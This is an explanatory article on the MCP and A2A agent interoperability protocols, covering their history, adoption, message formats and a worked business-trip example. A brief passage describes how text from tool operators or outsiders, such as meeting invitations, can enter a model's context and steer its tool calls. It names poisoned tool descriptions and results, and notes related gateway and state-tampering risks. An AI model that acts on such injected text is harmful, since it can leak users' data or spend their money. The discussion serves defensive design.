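# Agent interoperability protocols and the risks of linking AI systems

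## From separate assistants to linked agents

Agent interoperability protocols are published rules that let AI systems from different makers use outside tools and hand work to one another. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects one agent to another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. Before then, AI assistants mostly worked alone or used connections that their developers had built one at a time. The protocols make such connections easier to build, which changes both what the systems can do and what can go wrong.

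An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and takes actions towards a goal, usually by calling tools. The model only produces text and cannot open a calendar or send an email by itself, so a developer surrounds it with software and gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs the tool's code and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model may then make more calls before it produces a final answer.

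A tool call can be very small. A sample in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes contains little more than a method (`tools/call`), a tool name (`search`) and one input, the query "otters". The model supplies the tool name and the query, but the surrounding program can either send the message or block it. The program's developers can therefore add checks there, whatever the model produces.

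When it launched MCP, Anthropic wrote that even the most sophisticated models were "constrained by their isolation from data". *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) lists what an isolated assistant lacks: up-to-date information, a way to act in the world and a connection to other systems. It has only its training and whatever the user pastes into the conversation. The user copies text in, reads the reply and carries out any action herself. This is slow, but it gives a person the chance to see everything that goes in or out. A link is a working connection over which an agent calls a tool or another agent. With a link, text from outside can reach the model before anyone has read it, and the model's output can change a calendar or spend money without anyone retyping it.

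### The connector arithmetic

Developers could link assistants to outside systems before MCP, but each link needed its own code. Connecting 20 AI applications to 500 tools this way takes 20 × 500 = 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, developers implement it once for each application and each tool, for a total of 20 + 500 = 520 implementations. In general, a shared protocol replaces N × M connectors with N + M implementations for N applications and M tools. The gap widens as either number grows. For example, adding a twenty-first application takes one implementation instead of 500 more connectors.

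When agents call other agents, any one of them may need to reach any other, and a hundred agents form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chains and financial services repeatedly found that agents built on different frameworks could not exchange work without code for that particular pairing, and they had to start again with every new vendor. The foundation is the industry body that now hosts both protocols, so it has an interest in this account. Common protocols also let a company mix providers and choose among them on cost, performance or other needs, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

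The arithmetic slightly overstates the benefit of the standards. Nobody needs all 10,000 combinations, and a firm with one application and 500 tools saves nothing (500 connectors without a standard, 501 implementations with one). The arithmetic also leaves out much of the work. The MCP maintainers wrote in a July 2026 announcement that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization, which means establishing what each party may do (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Even with a shared message format, the operator of each tool still has to decide who gets access, and to what.

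### How both protocols came to one foundation

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it as open source on 25 November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates to an AI application, and the release included ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. Google followed with A2A on 9 April 2025. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a complement to MCP, for connecting an agent to other agents. A calendar tool carries out the operation that the caller names, whereas a remote agent receives a task from a client agent and works out how to do it, perhaps over hours or days. The two agents need not share memory or tools.

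On 23 June 2025, Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software including the Linux kernel. The donation included the specification, the software development kits (SDKs, ready-made code for building on a protocol) and other developer tools, according to *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025). Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding members.

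IBM Research launched a rival protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), in March 2025, a month before Google launched A2A. On 29 August, Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that ACP would merge into A2A and that the IBM team would wind down separate development. IBM got a seat on A2A's technical steering committee.

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The project kept the same maintainers and governance model, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

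A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, in March 2026. On 28 July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) published what they called its largest revision since launch. The revision removes the session that tied an application to one running copy of a server, so any copy can now answer any request, and it breaks compatibility with older software in several places. It is still the current version. The maintainers have since moved to two releases a year, and the next is scheduled for 30 March 2027. On 17 August 2026 A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Protocols outside that foundation include the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives agents decentralised identities and a way to find one another, and Agora, which lets agents negotiate their own message formats through shared documents.

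The foundation justifies this arrangement by arguing that direct competitors will only build on a protocol that none of them controls. IBM folded its own protocol into A2A two months after Google gave up ownership, which fits that argument. But the arrangement is neutral only between vendors. When IBM joined the steering committee, the other seats belonged to Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP, all of which sell agents or the platforms that run them.

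### What the adoption figures count

Developers are building with MCP. In December 2025, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and over 97 million SDK downloads a month. In late July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads above 400 million a month, while the Model Context Protocol announcement of the same day put them at close to half a billion. Over those months, Claude's directory grew from more than 75 connectors to more than 950 servers, which Anthropic says millions of people use every day.

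Download counts don't measure how many systems are linked, because automated build systems can fetch the same package each time they run, and a developer who downloads an SDK may never connect anything with it. Figures on actual use are scarce. One comes from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software. Austin Parker, its director of AI strategy, said in the July announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries on Honeycomb. This is one company's remark about its own product in a promotional setting, but it does measure work done. If it is right, agents are already a sizeable class of customer for some services.

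A2A's adoption is usually measured by the number of organisations that support it. This number is almost no guide to traffic, because an organisation can lend its name without sending any messages, and a heavy user counts the same as an idle one. Google launched the protocol with more than 50 partners. The Linux Foundation (2025) reported more than 100 supporting organisations in June 2025, and Surapaneni and Stephens (2025), in *Announcing a complete developer toolkit for scaling A2A agents on Google Cloud*, reported over 150 at the end of July. Eight months later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) again gave a figure of more than 150. Within a week, Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number of supporting technology companies at over 100, and in August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation reported over 150.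 That was the same figure as in July 2025, although the protocol had since gone from version 0.3 to 1.0 and Microsoft and AWS had built it into their cloud platforms.

Named deployments are better evidence. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, its operating system's assistant, and agents inside apps. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Tencent's WeChat is connecting to such assistants so that users can start a message or call by asking the assistant. Surapaneni and Stephens report that Tyson Foods and Gordon Food Service have been building agents that pass product data and sales leads between the two companies. None of these accounts includes usage figures.

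The best independent measurement suggests that the public network of A2A agents is very small. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), published in November 2026, reports a search of 36.1 million internet domains for Agent Cards, the documents in which A2A agents state their name, address, skills and login requirements. The search found 310, about one for every 116,000 domains. It could not reach private agents, and most of the business uses that A2A's backers describe would be invisible to such a scan. Client agents can also find cards through a registry or at an address an administrator enters by hand. The figure of 310 is therefore only a minimum for the number of A2A agents. Still, it is evidence against the idea that agents routinely discover and hire strangers on the open web. Most A2A links today probably join parties that already had dealings with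 each other.

### A work trip and two baselines

Suppose an employee asks her assistant to arrange two days in Lisbon for a client meeting. The assistant uses MCP to call a calendar tool and find free dates. It then uses A2A to ask a travel company's agent to arrange flights and a room within a budget. The travel company's agent books the flights and engages a third agent, which belongs to a hotel, for the room. The confirmations return to the assistant through the travel company's agent, and the assistant adds the trip to the calendar.

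The employee is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. The delegation chain is the series of handovers from the principal to the last agent. Here it runs from the employee to her assistant, then to the travel company's agent, then to the hotel's. She chose the assistant, and she or her employer may have chosen the travel company, but she did not choose the hotel's agent and may never learn that it exists. That agent still ends up with her name, her dates and a claim on her employer's money. Surapaneni and colleagues launched A2A with a similar example, in which a hiring manager's agent asks other agents to find candidates and later to run background checks.

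Many things can go wrong on such a trip for reasons unrelated to links, such as a model misreading a date. To identify the risks that links add, we can compare the trip with an unlinked baseline, in which the same agents do the same kind of work with no links to outside tools or other agents. In the baseline, the employee reads her own calendar and types the free dates into the assistant. She then copies the assistant's draft request into an email to the travel company. Staff there paste it into their own agent and then write to the hotel, where a clerk does the same. A risk counts as added by linkage if it is absent from the baseline or smaller there.

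"Smaller" can mean rarer or less harmful. The models probably misread the date about as often in both versions, but in the unlinked one several people handle the dates before anyone pays. If they catch some of the errors, linkage adds only the errors they would have caught. A leak of the employee's other appointments to the hotel counts in full as a risk of linkage, because the unlinked assistant has never seen her calendar and has no channel to the hotel. The test also requires evidence about the unlinked version, because an experiment that reports only how often linked agents fail doesn't show how much risk linkage adds, however alarming the rate.

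The unlinked baseline cannot separate the effect of linking from the effect of the standard. That takes another comparison, with the same links built as custom connectors instead of through MCP and A2A. Write U for the expected harm from some risk in the unlinked version, C for the harm with custom connectors and S for the harm with the standard protocols. Then

S − U = (C − U) + (S − C)

where C − U is the effect of the links, however anyone builds them, and S − C is the effect of the standard. To take invented numbers: if 1,000 trips produce 10 bookings on the wrong dates in the unlinked version, 16 with custom connectors and 14 with the protocols, then linkage adds 4. The links account for 6, and the standard takes 2 away.

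S − C can be positive or negative. The July 2026 revision of MCP requires applications to check which login service sent a response, which closes a known way of confusing one service with another. Developers of custom connectors would each have had to find and fix that hole separately. But a flaw in a popular SDK can reach every product built with it, while a flaw in a custom connector's own code stays in that connector.

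The custom-connector baseline holds the number of links fixed, but a cheap standard changes that number more than anything else. Nobody would have written 10,000 connectors, but once 520 implementations exist, all 10,000 combinations are available, and people will use some that no one would have paid to build. Part of the standard's effect on risk comes from those extra links, which should be compared with having no link at all.

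## How an agent reaches tools through the Model Context Protocol

When the employee's assistant looks for free dates, the request goes through three pieces of software. The host, here the assistant she types into, is the AI application that runs the model and controls which servers it connects to. The MCP server is the program that gives access to her calendar. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server, so an assistant linked to a calendar, an email account and a travel site runs three clients. An MCP client is unrelated to the client agent in A2A.

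This arrangement limits what each server can see. Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol specification, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The calendar server receives two dates but not the message in which the employee explained why she is going to Lisbon. But the isolation only holds between servers. The host combines everything they return into one context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. If the model copies an appointment from the calendar into a request to the travel site, only the host can stop it.

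An MCP server can run on the user's own computer or somewhere else. The client starts a local server as a subprocess, and the two exchange lines of text through the server's standard input and output, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* defines. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP was designed for this case, in which a single application such as Claude Desktop communicates with a process on the same machine. Remote servers use Streamable HTTP, and each can handle many clients. The server has one web address, and the client sends each message there as a separate HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when it submits a form. The messages mean the same thing either way, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of the transports. They follow JSON-RPC, an older convention in which a request carries a method name, parameters and an id, and the reply repeats the id.

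A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. The main difference between them is who decides when to use them:

| | What it is | Who decides to use it | Example from a calendar server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function that takes inputs and returns a result | The model | Find free days, or create an event |
| Resource | Read-only data that can go into the context | The host application | The whole of December as a document |
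| Prompt | A ready-made template for a request | The user | A "plan a trip" command with blanks for the city and dates |

A developer can offer the same calendar in more than one of these ways. In a sample travel planner in the Model Context Protocol documentation, the user attaches a month of her calendar as a resource before the model starts, and the model later calls a tool to add the trip. Attaching the month leaves the choice with a person or the application, but it shows the model every appointment in that month. A lookup tool lets the model decide whether to look and at which dates, but it can expose less data by returning only the free days.

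### One calendar lookup, step by step

Suppose the employee asks for two free days for Lisbon before Christmas. She or her employer has already connected the assistant to the calendar server. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the reply contains a definition of each tool, such as this one:

```json
{
  "name": "find_free_days",
  "description": "Lists the days without appointments between two dates.",
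  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
      "to": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
    },
    "required": ["from", "to"]
  }
}
```

The server's operator decides which tools to list and how to describe them. The list can depend on the caller's permissions, so a user with read-only access might never see a tool that deletes events.

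The host then puts the definitions into the model's context along with the employee's message. It can leave some out, and it may have to rename others, because two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. The model chooses a tool based on the names, descriptions and lists of inputs, along with anything it learned in training about similar tools. It has no access to the tools' code, so a vague description can lead it to choose the wrong one.

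Next the model picks `find_free_days` and writes the arguments. Nobody has told it which dates "before Christmas" covers, so it has to settle on a range itself. The client turns its choice into a request:

```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_free_days",
    "arguments": { "from": "2026-12-07", "to": "2026-12-18" }
  }
}
```

Before the request leaves, the host decides whether to send it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. The specification uses "should" for recommendations like these and "must" for requirements. Developers are also free to design the interface as they like, so a host can send every call without asking anyone and still comply. Developers can also let users approve some operations in advance. Many hosts would probably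 send a search for free days without asking but ask before making a booking.

In practice, the host's developer, the employer or the user decides which operations are safe enough to run without asking the user first. A server can attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, but the host must treat them as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

The calendar server must check the inputs and the caller's access. It then runs its own code, which the host cannot inspect, and replies:

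```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Free: 9-10 December, 16-17 December." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

These messages follow the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) but omit the metadata that real ones carry. A result can also contain images, audio or structured data. If the tool's definition includes an output schema, the client can check that the result has the right form, such as a list of dates. This check won't catch a wrong date in the right format.

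The host should validate the result before adding it to the model's context. The model then reads the free days and either answers the employee or calls another tool.

Most errors take the same route. If the model had given dates in the past, the server could have returned a result with `isError` set to true and an explanation of the problem. The client should pass the explanation to the model, which can then correct the dates and try again. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a different kind of error, which the client may keep from the model because the model is less likely to be able to fix it.

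### What the July 2026 revision changed

The lookup above follows the revision of 28 July 2026. Under the previous revision, from November 2025, the client had to complete a handshake before it could ask for the tool list. It sent an `initialize` message with its protocol version, name and supported features, waited for the server's details, and confirmed. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to repeat on every later request. *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* (Vaswani, 2026) points out that the handshake was compulsory, but implementers could always choose whether to use session IDs.

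A session causes no trouble on one person's laptop, because only one copy of the server is running. A company that offers a calendar service to millions of people runs many copies behind a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming requests among them. If copy A holds the session in memory and the next request goes to copy B, B has no record of the session. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, operators had to send each client to the same copy every time or give all the copies a shared session store.

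The revision removes both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a metadata field called `_meta`, and the client should add its name there too. A remote request also has a few headers, lines that come before the body of an HTTP message. One repeats the protocol version, and two more give the method and the tool:

```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
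Mcp-Name: find_free_days
```

Because the request headers include the tool's name, a company can put a gateway between its staff and outside servers that counts, routes or blocks calls by tool without reading the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server to reject any request whose headers and body don't match. Otherwise a caller could get past the gateway by naming a harmless tool in the header and a different one in the body. The maintainers also standardized the names of metadata fields for tracing, so that an operator can follow a call from the host through the MCP server to whatever that server calls next.

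Some tools need to remember things between calls. A travel server, for example, may have to keep track of a half-finished booking. Its developer can now have one tool create the booking and return an identifier, or handle, which the model passes as an ordinary argument in later calls. The maintainers argue that this often works better than a hidden session because the model can see the handle, reason about it and use it across several tools, but they offer no measurements. A drawback is that continuity now depends on the model copying a string correctly. An operator who requires a login should therefore check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle, and not treat possession of it as proof of permission.

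#### Discovery and caching

The old handshake also gave the client the server's protocol version. Its replacement, a request called `server/discover`, returns the server's supported versions, capabilities and name. Every server must support this request, but a client can skip it and go straight to `tools/call`. If the server doesn't support the version in that call, it returns an error listing the versions it does support. The server's operator can enter any name for the discovery reply, and Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns developers not to rely on that name for security decisions. A later section covers how servers and clients prove their identity.

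Tool lists now come with an expiry time. Before the revision, a client could not tell a server whose tools change once a day from one whose tools change every second, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal for the change. Each list now has a `ttlMs` value, which sets how many milliseconds the client may treat it as fresh, and a `cacheScope`, which determines whether different users may share the stored copy. If `ttlMs` is 300,000, the assistant can reuse the calendar's tool list for five minutes.

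Servers should also return their tools in the same order each time. Model providers can reuse the work of processing a prompt if its opening text has not changed, and reordering the tool list prevents this reuse.

The expiry time is only an estimate, and an operator may change the list before it runs out. A client can learn of changes sooner by opening a long-lived `subscriptions/listen` request, over which the server sends change notices. Otherwise, it may show the model an outdated description for the rest of the five minutes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the maintainers' Python SDK sets the expiry time to zero and the scope to private by default, so the new fields don't save any requests until a developer sets a longer time.

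#### Questions in the middle of a call

Suppose the employee has a work calendar and a family calendar, and the server needs to know which to search. Previously the server sent its own request to the client over a connection that both had to keep open, which again tied the client to one copy of the server. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* defines the new method:

1. The server answers the `tools/call` with a result of type `input_required`, which contains the question and usually a string called `requestState`.
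2. The original request ends there, and no connection stays open.
3. The client puts the question to the employee, who picks the work calendar.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new id, with her answer and the unchanged `requestState`.
5. Any copy of the server can now finish the job, because the second request contains everything it needs.

The server stores nothing between the two calls. Instead, it sends its state to the client in `requestState`, and the client returns it with the second call. A malicious client could alter that state, so the server must verify it if anything important depends on it.

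Supabase, a database company, wanted its MCP tools to request confirmation before running a query that deletes data. Inian Parameshwaran, its head of product, said in the Model Context Protocol announcement that this had been hard because the company ran its server without sessions. The announcement is promotional, but the change does remove the obstacle he described.

A server can now ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from the user's client, so every question can be traced to something the user or her agent started. The server isn't guaranteed an answer, and the specification allows the client to gather one "from the user or other sources", so an operator who receives a yes can't conclude from the protocol alone that a person gave it.

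#### Long jobs

Finding a date when forty colleagues are all free might take minutes, which is a long time to hold a web request open. An earlier version of the protocol had experimental support for such jobs, which it called tasks, but this support relied on sessions. The maintainers have moved tasks into an extension, an optional addition that a client and server can use if both support it.

With the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, the server can answer a `tools/call` with a task identifier instead of a result. The client can then check the task's status with `tasks/get`, supply further input with `tasks/update` or stop the task with `tasks/cancel`. The client declares that it can handle tasks, and the server decides which calls to run as tasks. If the client saves the identifier, it can resume checking after a crash.

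The revision also removed the ability to resume a broken reply. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a client that loses its connection partway through a response must send the request again as a new one. Repeating a search for free days does no harm, but if the call was to book a flight, the server might have made the booking just before the connection dropped. The repeat could then book a second seat unless the server's developer has guarded against duplicates. For calls that run as tasks, a saved task identifier avoids this problem, unless the connection fails before the identifier arrives.

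#### Roots, Sampling and Logging

The maintainers also deprecated three features, none of which the calendar lookup uses. Deprecated features still work for at least twelve months, but developers should not build on them.

- **Roots** let the host tell a server which folders to work in. Developers can pass folders or files as tool inputs, or put them in the server's configuration.
- **Sampling** let a server request output from the host's model. Developers who need a model can call a model provider directly.
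- **Logging** let a server send diagnostic messages to the client through MCP. Local servers can write them to the standard error stream, and OpenTelemetry, a widely used monitoring standard, covers the rest.

Each feature duplicated something developers could already do by other means, and dropping all three leaves less for every new client and server to implement. But Sampling also routed a server's requests to use the host's model through the host, which could show them to the user or refuse them. When a server calls a model provider itself, the host doesn't see the request. If the calendar company's tool sends the employee's appointments to a second model to summarise them, her assistant receives no notice of this through MCP.

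The Agentic AI Foundation expected the revision to require modest updates to most servers that only look things up, such as the calendar server here. It advised developers whose servers rely on sessions or long-running work to plan a broader migration. Old and new servers will both be in use for some time, and the specification includes rules for clients that have to work with both.

### The model's choice and the operator's text

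The model still picks the tool after all of these changes. In a conventional integration, a programmer writes the instruction to fetch the calendar, and a reviewer can read the code to find out when that will happen. With MCP, the developer and the user decide which tools are available, and the model chooses among them while it runs. An assistant that has 10 tools and makes 5 calls has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences of calls, not counting differences in their arguments, so no developer can test them all. A host can still forbid particular calls or require approval for them, but its rules have to cover sequences that nobody has seen.

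The model's choice depends on its context, part of which the server's operator writes. The operator supplies the tool names and descriptions, the results and the error messages. A discovery reply can also include a field called `instructions`, which gives models plain-language guidance on how to use the server. Guidance from the operator is useful. For instance, the Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest that a shop should state in a tool's description that baskets expire after 24 hours, so that the model can take this into account.

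A tool's description can also affect the model when the model never calls the tool, because the host typically loads the definitions before the model chooses. Text from the calendar company may therefore be in the context while the model writes a request to the travel site. Outsiders other than the operator can put text there too. Anyone who can send the employee a meeting invitation can write text that a calendar tool may later return in a result. The model may read such text before she does and base its next call on it, which makes poisoned tool descriptions and results possible.

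## How an agent hands work to another through Agent2Agent

The calendar server has returned two free days, 9 and 10 December, and the assistant now needs to book flights and a hotel room. A calendar tool takes two dates and returns a list, but booking a trip involves choices that the employee hasn't spelled out, such as whether to save 80 euros by landing at midnight. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the difference with a car repair shop run by agents. A customer writes "My car is making a rattling noise", and the shop's agent has to work out what to do. When a mechanic agent needs the car's error codes, it makes a fully specified request by calling `scan_vehicle_for_error_codes(vehicle_id='XYZ123')`.

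In A2A, the client agent describes the result it wants, and the remote agent plans the work, which may include asking questions or engaging other agents. The remaining difference between A2A and MCP is who decides how to do the work, since MCP now also allows long jobs and questions. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's agent that orders an ingredient from a supplier's agent. If the ingredient is out of stock, the supplier's agent can suggest a substitute, so the final order may differ from the original request.

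### Finding an agent and reading its card

The assistant starts with the travel company's Agent Card. If it knows the company's domain, it can look for the card at a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A2A doesn't prescribe a global registry, as Jones and Blount point out, so an organisation can use a public catalogue, keep an internal one or enter the card's address in a settings file. A shortened card might look like this:

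```json
{
  "name": "Example Travel Agent",
  "description": "Arranges flights and hotels for business trips.",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://agent.travel.example/a2a/json",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0" },
    { "url": "https://agent.travel.example/a2a/rpc",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
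  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "login": {
      "openIdConnectSecurityScheme": {
        "openIdConnectUrl": "https://login.travel.example/.well-known/openid-configuration"
      }
    }
  },
  "skills": [
    { "id": "business-trip",
      "name": "Business trip booking",
      "description": "Books flights and a hotel within a budget.",
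      "tags": ["flights", "hotels"],
      "examples": ["Two days in Lisbon for under 900 euros"] }
  ]
}
```

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept". Unlike an MCP tool, a skill has no schema for its inputs, and an A2A message has no standard field for naming a skill. When the assistant chooses "Business trip booking", it is therefore choosing an agent and wording its request to fit that skill. The travel company's agent then decides what the request requires.

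The travel company writes its own skill descriptions. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), compares the examples in a skill to product copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. The card doesn't show how often the agent books the right flight. The company can sign the card as evidence of who published it and that nobody has altered it, but the signature doesn't show that the agent is competent.

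The `capabilities` field is more binding. For example, if an agent's card doesn't offer push notifications, the agent must return a specific error when a client tries to set them up. A company can also provide a fuller card to clients that have logged in, which might include a skill for booking at a corporate client's negotiated rates.

The `securitySchemes` field lists the login methods the agent accepts. The travel company uses OpenID Connect, a common standard for signing in through a separate login service. The assistant gets its credentials from that service, outside A2A, and attaches them to every request it sends to the agent.

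### From a request to an itinerary

The assistant's model then writes the request, and its software sends it:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Book flights to Lisbon and a hotel for a meeting on 9-10 December, up to 900 euros in total." }
    ]
  },
  "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
}
```

The role is `ROLE_USER` even though a model wrote the text. The field only records that the message went from the client to the remote agent, so the travel company can't use it to tell whether a person has seen the request.

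The remote agent can answer a simple question with a single message, which ends the exchange. For anything longer it creates a task, a record of the job with its own identifier:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-7",
    "contextId": "ctx-lisbon",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED" }
  }
}
```

The assistant gets this reply quickly because it set `returnImmediately` to true. Without that setting, the call stays open until the task finishes or the agent needs something from the client. One passage of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the operation to return at once, but a later passage makes waiting the default, as does Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data types. Ghumare suspects that this default causes many of the complaints about calls timing out.

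A task then moves through some of the following states:

| State | Kind | On the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Active | The travel company's agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | Active | It is comparing flights |
| Input required | Paused | It needs to know the departure city |
| Authentication required | Paused | It needs approval for a non-refundable room |
| Completed | Final | It has booked the flights and the room |
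| Failed | Final | An error in the airline's system has ended the job |
| Canceled | Final | The assistant has called off the trip in time |
| Rejected | Final | The agent has decided not to take the job |

The assistant's request omits the employee's departure city, so the travel company's agent pauses the task and asks for it. The assistant replies with a new message that has the same task identifier. Google Cloud defines the paused state as a need for "additional user input", but A2A cannot ensure that the input comes from the user. The assistant's model may guess the city from the employee's calendar, and the guess reaches the travel company with the same `ROLE_USER` label as an answer from her.

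#### Approvals along the chain

Besides logins, an agent can use the "authentication required" state when it needs a token to call another service, or when a person should approve an action before the agent takes it. These requests can travel up the delegation chain. If the hotel's agent needs approval for a non-refundable room, it pauses its task with the travel company's agent, which can pause its own task with the assistant, which asks the employee. She then decides based on an explanation that two other agents have relayed.

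Any resulting credential should go directly to the agent that asked for it, over a secure channel outside A2A. If it went back down the chain in ordinary messages, every agent along the way could read it. Once the hotel's agent has the credential, it can continue without waiting for another message, so the travel company's agent has to keep watching the task or it may miss the result.

#### Collecting the results

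When the task is complete, the assistant collects the outputs, which A2A calls artifacts. An artifact can hold text, files, links to files or structured data. The itinerary might arrive as data that the assistant can copy into the calendar, and the tickets as a PDF.

Results belong in artifacts rather than messages because an agent may not keep every message, and a client that loses its connection may never see some of them. If the travel company's agent says the fare is non-refundable only in a progress message, the assistant could miss it.

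If the employee wants an extra night after the task is finished, the assistant has to start a new task, because the agent must refuse further messages to the old one. If she decides against the trip while the agent is still working, the assistant can ask it to cancel the task, but the agent may be too late or unable to stop. Canceling the task also doesn't refund a ticket that the agent has already bought.

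Repeated requests are a problem here, as in MCP. If the connection fails just after the assistant sends its first message, sending it again could create two tasks and two bookings. The agent's developer can use `messageId` to detect the duplicate, but the specification doesn't require this.

### Following a job that takes hours

The assistant can track a task's progress in three ways. The simplest is polling, which means repeatedly asking for the task's current state. Polling works even behind a firewall that blocks all incoming traffic, but it is wasteful. If a booking takes six hours and the assistant asks once a minute, it sends 360 requests to learn of perhaps four changes.

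With streaming, the assistant opens one connection, and the agent sends each change over it as it happens. If the connection drops, the assistant can open another, and the agent first sends the task's current state. Several programs can watch the same task, so the employer's travel desk could also follow the booking.

Push notifications suit jobs where neither side should have to hold a connection open. The assistant registers a web address, and the agent sends an HTTP request there when the task changes. The address must be reachable from outside, so it can belong to a server run by the assistant's vendor but usually not to a program on the employee's laptop. The agent must try to deliver each notification at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures. It may also deliver the same notification twice, so the assistant's software must not add the trip to her calendar a second time.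 The agent should also refuse addresses on private networks, because a malicious client could otherwise use the agent to send requests to someone's internal systems.

Before version 1.0, a client that lost its task identifiers also lost the work, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A client can now ask the agent for a list of tasks, which must include only those the client is allowed to see.

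#### The context identifier

The list can be even narrower, because each task belongs to a context. The travel company's agent returned the context identifier `ctx-lisbon` with the first task. If the assistant includes this identifier when asking for the extra night, the agent can treat the new task as part of the same conversation and may already know the hotel and the budget. A2A Project's *Life of a Task* adds that a remote agent built on a language model can use the identifier to choose which earlier text to give the model.

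The agent's operator decides how much it remembers, can delete old contexts, and should publish the rules for doing so. The identifier `ctx-lisbon` covers only the conversation between the assistant and the travel company's agent. That agent's exchange with the hotel's agent has its own identifier, so nobody can use `ctx-lisbon` to trace the whole chain unless the agents' operators arrange to share an identifier.

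#### Three ways to carry the same messages

A2A defines its tasks and messages separately from the format that carries them. The three standard formats, called bindings, are JSON-RPC, which MCP also uses; gRPC, which lets programs call each other using compact binary messages; and HTTP+JSON, which works like an ordinary web API. A client sends a message by calling the `SendMessage` method in JSON-RPC or gRPC, or by posting to `/message:send` in HTTP+JSON. An agent that offers more than one binding must offer the same functions through each.

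The Agent Card lists an agent's bindings in order of preference, and the client should use the first one it supports. The client also has to state its protocol version with every request. If it leaves the version out, the agent assumes version 0.3, so it can treat a new client as an old one. An operator can support both old and new clients by listing an interface for each version.

### What the client agent cannot see

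While the travel company's agent is working, the assistant sees the task's state and any messages the agent sends, but not the agent's model, plan, memory or tools. Under this A2A design principle, called opaque execution, agents cooperate using only the skills they declare and the information they exchange. The assistant may not learn about the hotel's agent either. An Agent Card has a field for the organisation that provides the agent, but neither the card nor the task record has a field for subcontractors. An operator can disclose them in a message or in free-form metadata, but A2A doesn't require it.

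Opacity protects trade secrets. The travel company's negotiated fares, instructions to its model and rules for choosing hotels are part of what it sells. It would have little reason to accept work from outside agents if their owners, who might include competitors, could see this information. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes this opacity as a privacy benefit.

It also lets each side change its own system. In Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026), a company's procurement agent passes large purchases to a compliance agent that a partner team maintains. The partner team can move its agent to another platform without changing the procurement agent's code, as long as the new version still follows A2A. If clients depended on the details of an agent's tools or prompts, the agent's operator could hardly improve it without breaking someone else's software.

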